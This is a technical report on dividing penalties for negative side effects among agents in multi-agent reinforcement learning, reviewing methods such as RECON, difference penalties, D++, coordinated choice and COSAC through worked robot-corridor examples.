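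Shapley shares also take a lot of computation. Without any symmetry to exploit, computing one agent's share requires knowing the harm with and without that agent for every group of the others. There are 512 such groups when there are ten agents in total, and about 6 × 10^29 when there are a hundred.

Still, the method suits questions about the past. *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures* uses Shapley values to divide the blame for a fleet's poor performance among the faulty events that led to it. The harm has already happened, and the reader of the diagnosis wants shares that add up to it. But an agent that learns from its shares chooses by comparing them across outcomes, and the method doesn't guarantee that a smaller share means less total harm.

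Recent work with language models has nonetheless used Shapley shares in training. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which trains a planner and its worker agents on Shapley-based credit. On the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00 for the baseline, 47.60 when only the planner got credit, 48.00 when only the workers did, and 50.76 when both did. SHARP divides credit for good answers, where a flawed division may still push every agent in a useful direction, and its results are only weak evidence about dividing a harm.

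A harm that consists of an omission is easy to misattribute, because no agent's text contains it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the score of a joint answer among three agents, using a rubric in which some items have negative weight. One item takes off 9 points if the answer fails to oppose cannabinoid patches clearly. According to the paper's ground truth, every group of agents incurs this penalty, so each agent's Shapley share should be 3 points. The attribution method instead inferred that only groups containing agent B incur it, which would give B all 9 points. The paper traces a similar error on another penalty item to confusion between the agents that trigger a violation and those that avoid it.

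### How RECON divides the blame

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), the most direct attempt to turn a joint side-effect penalty into individual ones. Each robot first plans only for its own task, which gives its "naive policy". A central monitor then scores the harm that these policies cause together. If the harm exceeds a tolerance, RECON divides it among the robots as blame, and each robot plans again, giving its task priority over reducing its blame.

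To work out the blame for robot i in a joint state s, RECON looks at the states that differ from s only in harm-relevant features that robot i controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Rustagi and Saisubramanian call these counterfactual neighbors. They argue that changing other features, such as the robot's location, would say nothing about the harm of several robots carrying large shelves at once. In this report's notation, with H* for the largest possible harm and ε for a tiny constant, the blame is

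b_i(s) = ½ · [ H* + ε + ( H(s) − min H(s′) ) ]

B_i(s) = H(s) · b_i(s) / ( b₁(s) + … + b_N(s) ),

where the minimum runs over the neighbors s′ that robot i could have brought about. The inner bracket is the harm the robot could have avoided. The second line rescales the numbers so that the blames add up to H(s).

The inner bracket is already a good penalty. If the robot's current state counts among its neighbors, the minimum depends only on the other robots, so the bracket is exactly matched. The later steps break this match. Adding H* to every robot's score before dividing limits the largest blame to about twice the smallest, however little harm a robot causes. In the saturating corridor example with ten robots, if four go through the corridor, each of them gets a blame of 1.70 and each of the six on the detour gets 1.55. A robot that leaves the corridor lowers its blame by only 0.36, although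 it lowers the harm by 2.23.

The size of the gap doesn't matter under the strict priority order these robots follow, but the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose a robot with a leaking drum can leave it in the aisle (a) or take it to a wash bay (a′), and a second robot can keep the bay's drain closed (c) or open it (d).

| | Drain closed (c) | Drain open (d) |
|---|---|---|
| **Aisle (a)** | 5 | 5 |
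| **Wash bay (a′)** | 6 | 0 |

Here H* is 6. With the drum in the aisle and the drain closed, neither robot could have reduced the harm by acting alone, so both have b = 3 and each gets half of the harm of 5 as blame, which is 2.5. If the first robot moves the drum to the bay while the drain stays closed, the harm rises to 6. The first robot could have avoided 1 of this, so it has b = 3.5, and the second could have avoided all 6, so it has b = 6. The first robot's blame is 6 × 3.5 / 9.5, or 2.21. The harm has risen while the first robot's blame has fallen, so RECON's blame isn't factored.

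The definition of neighbors leaves open whether the current state is one of them. If it isn't, the first robot's blame falls from 2.27 to 2.21, so the failure doesn't depend on the reading. The failure comes from how the harm is divided. The second robot's blame rises from 2.5 to 3.79, and because the blames must add up to the total harm, part of the first robot's blame moves to the second. As with the two corridors, the mistake could turn out well, since the second robot can now remove all the harm by opening the drain. That again depends on the second robot's planning, and on its task leaving it free to open the drain.

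The last step is a projection. B_i(s) depends on what all the robots are doing, but each robot plans separately and needs a penalty that depends only on its own local state, such as its position and its shelf. RECON sets the penalty for robot i's local state equal to B_i(s). The same local state occurs in many joint states, with a different blame in each, and the algorithm has no rule for combining these values. Read literally, it overwrites the previous value with each new one.

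After the projection, the penalty is effectively an own-action penalty and has the same limits. The penalties also no longer add up to the total harm by the time any robot uses them, even though making them add up is what distorted the blame. For example, if the stored values are 1.70 for the corridor and 1.55 for the detour, and new plans leave just one robot in the corridor, the penalties sum to 15.7 while the harm is 6.9.

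### What RECON was compared with

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated grid worlds, with five layouts of each.

| Domain | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater sampling, with robots modelled on salps, marine animals that form chains | Collect chemical samples and deliver them | Several robots carrying samples close to coral may damage it |
| Kitchen, adapted from the game *Overcooked* | Cook and deliver soup, or clean | Food and dishes near the garbage bins lower the quality of the food |
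| Warehouse | Fetch shelves, have them processed and return them | Several robots with shelves in one narrow corridor get in people's way |

Movements fail one time in five, and finishing a task earns 100 points, minus 1 for each step. The harm is a sum of logarithms of the number of robots in each harmful condition, so each additional robot adds less harm than the one before, as in the corridor example. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose this shape because eleven robots blocking a corridor may be hardly worse than ten.

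They first varied the share of 25 robots that got new policies from 10% to 100%, starting with the robots that had the most blame. In the sampling and warehouse domains the harm stopped falling once half the robots had new policies, and in the kitchen it fell steadily. They updated half the robots in the later experiments. Updating all of them cut the harm by over 60% more, but they consider this impractical in large systems. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots as it rose from 10 to 100.

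A new plan can take a robot into states for which RECON never computed any blame, so the penalty there is zero by default. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model on the blame values to predict the penalty for unseen states from a few features, such as shelf size, shelf status and whether the robot is in a corridor. In most settings this generalized RECON did better than every other method tested, including plain RECON and a "considerate" reward that counts the blame of the other robots. Training the model on counterfactual states as well helped in only a few cases.

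The difference reward did badly. In the kitchen and the warehouse it did no better than the naive policy. But this baseline isn't the difference penalty of the earlier sections. Rustagi and Saisubramanian found that the standard version didn't fit their setting and changed it to

B_i(s) = H(s) − max H(s′),

which subtracts the worst that the robot could have done instead of the harm without it. They describe this as an aggressive assignment of blame that produces safer behavior. The formula seems to do the opposite. If the current state counts as a neighbor, the result is never above zero, and it is exactly zero when the robot is already doing its worst. A penalty of zero is also what unvisited states have by default, so a robot that carries a large shelf through a crowded corridor sees no reason to go elsewhere. If the current state doesn't count, that robot pays only the gap between a large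 shelf and the next worst option.

The modified baseline is a difference penalty with the worst action as its default, so it would rank a robot's options correctly if the penalty were known for all of them. It probably fails because that default is combined with a table full of zeros. A fairer baseline would subtract the minimum instead of the maximum, as the inner bracket of RECON's formula does before rescaling, and would use the same model to fill in the unseen states. Rustagi and Saisubramanian don't report this comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether making the blame add up to the total harm helps or hurts.

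The later version, published at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025, adds a test with mobile robots that carry boxes of different sizes. Rustagi and Saisubramanian compared RECON and its generalized version with the naive policy, the difference reward and the considerate reward. Generalized RECON differs from the difference reward both in its formula for blame and in the model that extends the blame to new states, so a better result wouldn't show which difference mattered. The harm in this test occurs when either robot, or both, crosses a marked spot with a box. Because one robot can cause the harm alone, a penalty based on that robot's own local state is nearly right even without dividing the blame. Rustagi and Saisubramanian present the test as a demonstration on real machines, but it is a weak test of how well the method divides blame.

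In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agents coordinate directly on a policy that reduces the harm, instead of dividing the harm among them. Rustagi and Saisubramanian split the penalty because, they argue, this kind of coordination can become intractable in large problems.

Designers of language-model agents have also penalized harm without dividing it among the agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favors that may break an absent team's work. A penalty on harmful favors reduced the rate of harm among "trap" favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for favors fell by the same amount. The paper also tested two kinds of automatic feedback in place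 of a penalty. If anything broke, one listed all the files that agents had edited in the last round, and the other used a counterfactual check to find the code that caused the failure. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favors in safer ways. The counterfactual check makes the same comparison as a difference penalty, but it returns a cause instead of a share of the harm, so there are no shares that must add up to the total.

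## What if no single agent could have prevented the harm?

If several agents cause a harm together, and any one of them could have stayed away without changing it, the difference penalty is zero for every agent. This happens with the threshold harm in the corridor once a fourth robot arrives.

| Robots in the corridor (k) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Difference penalty of each robot in the corridor | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
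| Sum of penalties | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

With three robots, any one of them could have kept the corridor open by taking the detour, so each gets the full penalty of 30, for a total of 90. With four robots, the other three would still block the corridor if one took the detour, so no robot gets a penalty, even though people are as stuck as they were with three.

The penalty is exactly matched in both cases. With four or more robots in the corridor, no single robot's choice changes the harm, so no factored penalty gives any of them a reason to leave, even with a better default action or a more accurate model of the harm. If ten robots choose at random, 848 of the 1,024 joint actions put at least four in the corridor.

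### A stable jam

Suppose the detour reduces a robot's task reward by 1, and define the loss as the harm plus the total reduction in reward. If all ten robots use the corridor, the loss is 30. If eight take the detour, the loss is 8. But when all ten are using the corridor and each has a difference penalty, none will switch, because a robot that takes the detour alone gives up 1 in reward and prevents no harm.

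The robots also tend to end up in the jam. With four to nine robots in the corridor, any robot on the detour gains 1 by coming back, and none in the corridor gains by leaving. The only other stable arrangements are the 45 with exactly two robots in the corridor, one for each pair. A third robot that joined them would gain 1 but get a penalty of 30. So the difference penalty keeps the robots in a good arrangement once they have found it, but it can't get them there from the jam, because eight robots would have to change their actions together.

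The arrangement the robots reach depends on how they start. If each robot uses the corridor half the time, going through adds 2.1 to the harm on average, more than the 1 a robot loses by taking the detour, and the robots can learn to stay out. If each uses it more than about 57% of the time, the average added harm falls below 1 and they learn to go in. Robots that have first learned their task alone, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian's do, all start by using the corridor. If each robot then tries the detour on 5% of its trips, one robot's choice affects the harm only when exactly seven of the other nine are also taking the detour, which happens about once in 39 million trips.

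Training methods for language models can miss this kind of harm too. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each agent with the change in the joint result when that agent is removed and the others are kept fixed. If two agents both introduce an error and either error alone would spoil the answer, removing one agent changes nothing. Removing both together would reveal the errors, but the method avoids listing subsets of agents, which the paper presents as an advantage because it saves computation. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* defines the output for any subset of agents by replacing all the others with a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing or a frozen reference model.

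### A temporary push

One remedy leaves the difference penalty alone and changes what the robots try while they learn. Potential-based reward shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is high where the designer wants agents to explore. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1, the detour has a potential of 10, and the starting point and the corridor have a potential of 0. A robot that takes the detour gains 10 on arrival. At the end of the trip the potential has to return to zero, so the robot loses 10 again. The extra rewards add up to zero on either route, which is why shaping of this kind leaves the Nash equilibria where they were. But a robot that hasn't yet learned about the later deduction will favour the detour. If the designer gives this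 potential to eight robots and they all respond before the effect wears off, they reach a good arrangement, and the difference penalty keeps them there. If only six do, they drift back.

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two methods and tested them on a version of the beach problem. With 100 agents and a capacity of seven per section, the score was highest with seven agents on each of four sections and everyone else on the fifth. One potential assigned specific agents to each section, with 72 in the middle one. Over 30 runs, agents with this potential and the difference reward settled 23.8 times faster than agents with the difference reward alone, though the designers had already built most of the answer into the potential. Another potential, which drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections,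 made the final result worse, since shaping can lead agents to a poor existing equilibrium even though it can't create a new one.

Their second test also has a plateau. Four agents started near the centre of a grid of 100 by 100 squares and had to observe four points near the corners. Observations from more than ten squares away were worth nothing, so the difference reward was zero over most of the grid. Adding a potential that grew with distance from the centre raised performance by 196% over the difference reward alone. But an agent can cross this plateau by itself if it walks far enough, while a robot in the jam needs seven others to get out.

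Devlin and colleagues also used the system's score without the agent as a potential, which needs no prior knowledge. Adding it to the team reward beat the plain team reward in all their tests. It wouldn't help a robot choose in the corridor, because the harm without that robot is the same whichever way the robot goes.

### Counting several robots at once

The other way to get off the plateau is to change the penalty so that it imagines several agents acting differently. Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, used this idea for the opposite problem, a task that several robots must do together. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2020), give the example of a table that takes three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift it before the others have learned to help is doing the right thing, but gets no reward. D++ asks what the score would be if n copies of the agent were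 helping:

D++(i, n) = [ G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z) ] ÷ n.

Dividing by n rewards the agent more for a task that needs one more helper than for one that needs five more. The difference reward gives no feedback until enough agents are present, and D++ stops giving feedback after that, so the method uses both. It first compares the difference reward with D++ for the largest number of copies the task could need. If the copies add nothing, the agent receives the difference reward. Otherwise, the method adds copies one at a time until the signal rises.

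In simulations with 12 robots and ten points that each needed three or six observers at once, Rahmattalabi and colleagues found that robots with D++ outperformed those with the team reward or the difference reward. They found the same with nine robots of three types and 15 points that needed a mix of types. But in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019) found that 18 rovers of three types failed to coordinate with standard D++, since copies of one type can't supply the missing types. Rovers that learned which types to imagine did over 40% better than rovers that picked types at random.

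Tasks that need larger groups are harder. Zerbel and Tumer placed two points, worth 10 and 4, on opposite sides of a plane. Six rovers had time to reach only one point, and all six had to observe it. In 30 runs, the team reward and the difference reward never produced a coordinated team, and D++ only sometimes did. Coordination became more reliable when they added a supervisor that chose the imagined partners, supplying useful ones at the point it was set to favor and inert ones at the other. In an easier version with three rovers, the team went to the richer point in every run when the supervisor favored it, and to the poorer point in 83% of runs when the supervisor favored that one. So a signal that rewards steps before they raise the score can lead agents to a worse result if the designer favors the wrong outcome.

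Clearing the corridor also takes a group, because the harm doesn't fall until eight robots have left. Adding copies of a robot on the detour doesn't help, because the corridor stays just as full. But the formula also allows negative n. At n = −1 it removes the agent and gives the difference reward, and at n = −m it removes the agent and m − 1 others like it. If we apply this to harm and choose the m that gives the largest value, a robot's penalty is 30 ÷ (k − 2) when k is at least 3. None of these papers tests this version. The table compares it with two simpler penalties that also aren't factored on the plateau.

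| Penalty for a robot in the corridor | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference penalty | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group removal | 0 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Equal share among robots in the corridor | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Flat charge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot on the detour gets no penalty in any row. If each detour adds a loss of 1 and the robots respond one at a time, group removal and the equal share, which is also the Shapley share here, lead robots to leave the corridor until two remain. The flat charge sends all ten away, for a total loss of 10 instead of 8. Group removal also leads to the right choice when detours add a larger loss. Starting from ten robots, eight detours are worth taking if each adds a loss of less than 3.75, which is exactly the group-removal penalty. RECON's blame falls from 3 to 2.31 for a robot that leaves at k =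 4, but stays at 3 for a robot that leaves a fuller corridor.

All of these penalties fail when the rest of the group doesn't change its behavior too. Suppose seven of the ten robots carry loads too wide for the detour. The other three leave to reduce their own penalties, but the seven still block the corridor, and the loss rises from 30 to 33. Under the difference penalty, the three would have stayed. Group removal also requires the designer to specify which other agents to remove. If the robots are interchangeable, only the number matters. Otherwise, the designer has to search through groups, and for any one of the ten robots, there are 36 possible groups of eight that include it.

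A designer could instead smooth the harm and keep the difference penalty. Devlin and colleagues note that difference rewards work best when the underlying reward has a slope everywhere. The jump of 30 could become a rise of 3.75 for each robot after the second, which would give each of ten robots in a jam a reason to leave. But if only three robots were in the corridor and a detour lowered each robot's reward by 5, all three would stay and block it, although one detour would clear it. Each would face a smoothed penalty of only 3.75 for staying, while the actual harm would be 30.

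### Deciding as a group

Robots that can communicate don't need a separate penalty for each robot. In Choudhury and colleagues' method, robots learn the value of joint actions and choose one together. Each robot first learns its own task and discards any action that would reduce its task reward by more than its slack allows. For each group whose members can cause a side effect together, one robot keeps a table of how harmful each combination of their actions is. The robots then exchange messages to find the combination with the least expected harm. In the corridor, they could compare ten robots going through with eight taking the detour, and choose the second.

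They tested this on robots pushing boxes in adjoining rooms, where two neighbours who push at once on certain floors make a loud noise and incur a penalty of 10. One alternative to coordination was to split each joint penalty equally among the group and let each robot learn separately. With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects and the equal split about 50%. In a comparison of problem sizes, six coordinating robots used 2.6% of their slack on average, against 9.5% for the equal split. With seven robots on larger grids, coordination removed 90% of the side effects but used 36% of the slack. An equal split within groups of the same size is factored but did worse than coordination, which shows that a factored signal doesn't replace choosing actions together.

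The box-pushing test contains no jam, though, because the noise needs two robots and either could prevent it alone. A second test, with painting robots, comes closer. Having more than one robot in a narrow corridor brings a penalty of 5, or 10 if a person is nearby, so a third robot adds no further penalty. With five robots, coordination did better than the equal split only when the slack exceeded 40% of the task value. The published results don't separate jams of two robots from larger ones.

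The method also suits larger jams less well, because it needs to know in advance which robots can cause harm together and assumes that these groups are small. If all ten robots belong to one group, its table has 1,024 joint actions for every state. Splitting the group into pairs makes the tables smaller, but no sum of pair penalties reproduces the threshold when three robots can block a corridor that no two of them block. A simpler version of this problem arises in *COSAC* (2026), a method for teams of agents that act in turn. Two agents each choose among four actions, and the reward is +1 if their choices have the same parity and −1 otherwise. As with the two valves, no sum of separate terms for the two agents fits this reward. Adding a term for each of the 16 pairs of actions improves the estimates of credit without extra reward measurements. A threshold of three robots would need terms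 for triples.

The robots also have to learn that they can avoid the harm by acting together. Choudhury and colleagues trained a model of the harm on people's approval or disapproval of joint actions. In the box-pushing test, a model trained on random joint actions improved as people gave more feedback. A model trained on the robots' own trips gave unsteady results, because those trips mostly followed the policy each robot had learned for its task. For the painting robots, the two models did equally well with more feedback. In a jam of ten robots, their own trips would almost never include eight of them taking the detour, so the people giving feedback would rarely see an open corridor.

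## Does the match survive when effects unfold over time?

In the corridor, all the robots choose at the same moment and the harm follows immediately. Real systems keep running, so harm may come long after the action that led to it. Other agents may also see what an agent did and respond, so a counterfactual that keeps their actions fixed can miss some or all of the effect.

Delay alone can break the exact match between penalty and harm. Learning agents usually discount later rewards and penalties. If an agent discounts by 1% per step, a harm of 10 that appears 200 steps later counts as only 1.3 when the agent chooses an action, while immediate task reward counts in full. Harm that appears after a training episode ends doesn't count at all. The designer can avoid both errors by penalizing the agent when it acts, but then someone has to predict the harm. Delay also makes the penalty harder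 to learn from, because the agent's effects get mixed with those of everything that happens in between.

### A blocked aisle

Suppose robot 1 either parks in an aisle or leaves it clear, and robot 2 sees this before picking its route. Robot 2 takes a fragile route past some glassware with probability 0.9 if the aisle is blocked and 0.1 if it is clear. The fragile route causes a harm of 10, and nothing else causes harm.

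Suppose robot 1 blocks the aisle and robot 2 goes past the glassware. The difference penalty compares this with a clear aisle but keeps robot 2 on the same route. The harm is 10 either way, so robot 1's penalty is 0, as it is in every other case. But if robot 2 can respond to what robot 1 does, the expected harm is 9 with a blocked aisle and 1 with a clear one. If robot 1 is equally likely to do either, the expected harm before it acts is 5. A penalty measured against this baseline is +4 if robot 1 blocks the aisle and −4 if it leaves the aisle clear.

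| Penalty for robot 1 (average) | Blocks the aisle | Leaves it clear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference penalty, keeping robot 2's route fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Team penalty | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Harm minus expected harm without robot 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Harm minus expected harm before robot 1 acts | 4 | −4 | 8 |

The difference penalty fails here because of its offset. The proof that H + f_i(w) is exactly matched assumes that agent i's action doesn't change w, the actions of the others. Here w is robot 2's route, which depends on robot 1, so the offset changes with robot 1's action and cancels the whole effect. The team penalty has no offset and still gives the right gap.

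So the offset may depend on anything the agent's action can't influence, such as what happened earlier or what unconnected agents do. If it depends on a later action that responds to the agent, it can cancel part of the harm the agent causes.

### Early work on sequences

The NASA group studied delay before it studied responses. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert had agents walk around a grid and collect tokens, each of which only one agent can pick up. An agent's difference reward at each step is the value that all the agents collect at that step minus what the others would have collected then if this agent had never been there. These step rewards add up to the difference reward for the whole episode.

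In their example, agent 2 can reach a token worth 10 in one step or a token worth 5 in two, and agent 1 reaches the first token one step after agent 2 could. If agent 2 takes the 10, its reward is +10 at the first step and −10 at the second, because agent 1 would otherwise have collected the token then. The total is 0, while taking the other token gives 5, so agent 2 learns to leave the 10 for agent 1. Harm is counted the same way, so a robot that breaks a vase just before another robot would have knocked it over gets a penalty of 10 and then a reward of 10.

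The refund is right only if the other robot would have taken the same path anyway. The grid experiment barely tested this assumption, since each agent appears to have observed only its own square. With 10 agents on a grid of 100 squares, those with difference rewards did almost as well as possible, those with the team reward learned slowly, and those rewarded for their own tokens did worse than random. As the number of agents grew towards 100, only those with difference rewards still worked well together.

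The aristocrat utility, which subtracts an average over the agent's possible actions, was impractical here because an agent with four possible moves at each of ten steps has 4^10, about a million, possible sequences. Tumer and colleagues averaged only over the four possible last moves, and this version did no better than the simpler difference reward.

Letting the rest of the system respond to a change in one agent's action usually means rerunning it from a different starting point, once for each agent. *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* (Wolpert and Lawson) gives a way to avoid these reruns when the system changes by known rules after the agents make their first moves. If the rules are linear, the final state is a sum of separate contributions from the agents. Suppose a room has 12 units of dust at the end of the day, and each box that robot 1 moved in the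 morning added 3. If robot 1 moved two boxes, the room would have had 6 units without it. This subtraction needs no second run, and robot 1 doesn't need to know what the others did. The signal is factored because the state left after subtracting robot 1's contribution doesn't depend on its action.

In simulations with 50 agents, this signal clearly beat the team reward. Wolpert and Lawson then let each agent observe only 75% or 25% of the final state. A signal that subtracted a partial counterfactual from the full score was factored but noisy. Using the partial state in both terms reduced the share of factored cases to about 90%, but agents with this signal consistently did better. With quadratic rules, the agent must subtract one term per agent in the system instead of a single term. For general nonlinear rules, the method relies on an approximation that works for small changes.

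Agogino and Tumer's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* connects credit over time with credit across agents. It treats each state in a single-agent problem as a separate decision-maker that chooses one move. The default for a state is to end the run there. If the run collects a reward of R₃ on the way into a state and R₄ on the way out, the difference reward for that state is (R₃ + R₄) − R₃ = R₄. In general, the difference reward is the sum of all the rewards that come after the decision, which is what Monte Carlo estimation, a standard learning method, uses. Another standard method, Q-learning, corresponds to a difference reward for a decision-maker that has to estimate the later rewards because it doesn't know them yet.

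Agogino and Tumer presented this as groundwork for problems with many agents and many steps. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a more recent attempt to assign credit across both agents and steps, for teams whose rewards are rare or delayed.

### Effects that pass through other agents

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines the effects that these methods include or leave out. The total counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and everything afterwards had responded, and what did happen. The state-specific effect is the difference when all later actions stay as they were, so it corresponds to the difference penalty. The total agent-specific effect is the difference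 when the agents respond as if the action had changed, but the environment changes only through their responses.

The paper shows with an example that the total effect isn't always the sum of the two partial effects. To see why, suppose robot 1 opens a gate at the top of a ramp. When robot 2 sees the open gate, it pushes a trolley through, and the trolley rolls down and causes a harm of 10. If only the gate changes and robot 2 still leaves the trolley alone, there is no harm. If only robot 2's behavior changes, the trolley stops at the closed gate and again there is no harm. Both partial effects are 0, but the total effect is 10.

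Their theorem covers such cases by measuring the effect through the surroundings in reverse. It starts with the gate open and robot 2 pushing, then closes the gate while robot 2 keeps pushing. This changes the harm by −10. Subtracting that from the agent-specific effect of 0 gives the total effect, 10.

Triantafyllou and colleagues applied this to a simulation in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis. In one failed treatment, they estimated that a different action by the clinician at step 10 would have led to success with 82% probability. They attributed 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's state. A penalty that kept the later actions fixed would have left out the 45.6%. Their framework builds on *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which isolates the part of an effect that passes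 through a chosen group of agents, such as the clinician alone. Both papers analyse the effects of actions and do not train agents on them.

### The sequential aristocrat utility

*COSAC* does train agents, in teams that act in a fixed order and share one reward at the end. Each agent sees what the earlier agents did. The paper's sequential aristocrat utility subtracts the reward that the team could expect just before the agent acted. For harm, agent k's penalty would be

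S_k = H(z) − E[ H | z₁, …, z_{k−1} ],

where z₁ to z_{k−1} are the earlier agents' actions, and the average covers agent k's own possible actions and everything the later agents might do in response. The paper proves that, among all baselines that depend only on the earlier actions, this one makes the expected square of the signal as small as possible, after averaging over the later agents. The reason is the same as for the original aristocrat utility.

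The paper also proves that this utility is factored. If all the other agents' actions stay the same, the baseline does too, so it cancels when agent k compares two actions. However, this proof keeps the later agents' actions fixed as well as the earlier ones. In the blocked aisle, robot 2 therefore takes the same route in both cases, so neither the harm nor the penalty changes. The proof is correct, but it leaves out robot 2's response, which is the reason for having a sequential version.

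The quantity that agents actually learn from is the average of S_k over the later agents' responses:

A_k = E[ H | z₁, …, z_k ] − E[ H | z₁, …, z_{k−1} ].

For robot 1, this is the +4 or −4. It isn't factored in the sense of the paper's proof, because it changes by 8 when robot 1 switches, although the harm wouldn't change if robot 2 kept the same route. But when agent k compares two actions after the same history, the second term cancels, so the difference in A_k equals the difference in expected harm when the later agents respond as they currently do. An exact match can therefore survive over time, but the penalty matches the expected harm given the other agents' policies, which is more useful than matching the harm given their actions.

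These penalties also nearly add up to the total harm. Suppose robot 1 blocks the aisle, which raises the expected harm from 5 to 9, and robot 2 then takes the fragile route, which raises it to 10. Robot 1 is charged 4 and robot 2 is charged 1, so the total is 5, which is the harm of 10 minus the 5 expected at the start. In general, each agent's baseline is the expected harm after the previous agent's action, so the intermediate terms cancel and the charges sum to H − E[H]. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that exact matching and adding up usually conflict, because that result is about matching the harm with all the other actions fixed. Robot 2 still faces the full gap of 10 between its two routes, even though it is charged only 1, because the safe route would have given it a charge of −9.

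The match depends on the other agents' current behaviour, which changes during training. Robot 2 has a strong reason to avoid the glassware whatever robot 1 does. Once robot 2 has learned to avoid it, blocking the aisle does no harm and robot 1's penalty falls to zero. Until then, robot 1 may give up task reward to prevent harm that robot 2 would soon have stopped causing anyway.

Letting later agents respond also makes the penalty harder to learn. Suppose 99 other robots later choose at random whether to use the additive corridor, whatever robot 1 does. Their choices add noise to H with a standard deviation of about 10, and a baseline that depends only on earlier actions can't remove it. If robot 1 learns directly from S_1, it needs about 14 trials of each action instead of one or two. The average A_1 has none of this noise, but it has to be calculated.

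### How COSAC estimates the average

COSAC has the team do the task several times and records the rewards. It then uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to model the reward as a sum of terms, one for each agent's action. To find an agent's credit, it generates imaginary continuations by letting the later agents respond to what has happened so far, and scores them with the fitted model. This takes extra computation but no extra measurements of the reward.

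With such a model, the credit splits into two parts. The direct effect is the agent's own term minus the average of that term over the agent's possible actions. The indirect effect is how much the agent's action changes the later agents' expected terms. When Robot 1 blocks the aisle, its direct effect is 0 and its indirect effect is 4. If no agent can see what the others do, the indirect effect is always 0.

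A sum of separate terms is wrong when actions interact. Suppose a harm of 10 occurs only if robot 1 opens the gate and robot 2 pushes the trolley, and all four combinations of actions are equally common in the data. The best additive model assigns a penalty of 5 for opening and 5 for pushing. Robot 2 can see the gate, so its penalty for pushing should be 10 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed, but the model assigns 5 in both cases.

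*COSAC* gives a two-term bound on this bias. The first term is how much the model's error changes with the agent's own action. The second is the model's largest error multiplied by how strongly the agent's action changes what later agents do. Both are zero if the model is exact.

The paper's parity game from the previous section has the same problem as the gate. With separate terms, the mean squared error of the estimated credit was 0.24 for the first agent and 1.74 for the second, which sees the first agent's choice. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced these errors to 0.11 and 0.64. But when the reward was additive, the pair terms raised the second agent's error from 0.03 to 0.10, because the model had more to estimate from the same 64 runs. A designer therefore benefits from knowing in advance which agents' harms interact.

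### What the COSAC experiments found

The paper's first test used simulated teams in which each agent picks one of four actions, so the true credit could be calculated exactly. With 16 agents and additive rewards, the mean squared error of COSAC's credits was one-thirtieth of the error when every agent received the same team-level credit. COSAC's model assumes additive rewards, so this is its most favourable case. In teams of four, COSAC still had the lowest error as interactions became stronger, though its error grew.

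Learning improved less than the accuracy of credit did. Averaged over different strengths of interaction and response, teams of ten had 18% less regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) with COSAC than with shared credit, while teams of two did slightly better with shared credit. When later agents had no tendency to copy earlier ones, removing the indirect effect from the method made no difference or helped slightly. The full method was clearly better when the copying parameter was 10 or more. At 10, an agent that would otherwise choose evenly copies its predecessor more than 99.9% of the time.

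The other two main tests trained teams of small language models.

| | Science questions | Python coding |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Four agents answer in turn | Planner, implementer, reviewer, finalizer |
| Tasks | 10 questions, one run each | 10 tasks, three runs each |
| Training regret, shared credit | 0.337 | 0.133 |
| Training regret, COSAC | 0.279 | 0.052 |
| Reduction | 17% | 61% |

In the first task, the reward was highest when all four agents agreed on the correct answer. Each run trained the team repeatedly on a single question, so the result measures how fast a team learns that question, not whether it gets better at science. When the reward was the share of correct agents, COSAC's advantage in regret was smaller, and teams with shared credit ended with a slightly higher reward.

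One task, converting degrees to radians, accounts for 81% of the gain in the coding result. On the other nine tasks, COSAC reduced regret by 24%. It did better than shared credit on three, equally well on two and worse on four. The paper calls the overall difference borderline, with a p-value of 0.051, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs. COSAC also used a learning rate four times as high, to compensate for its smaller credits.

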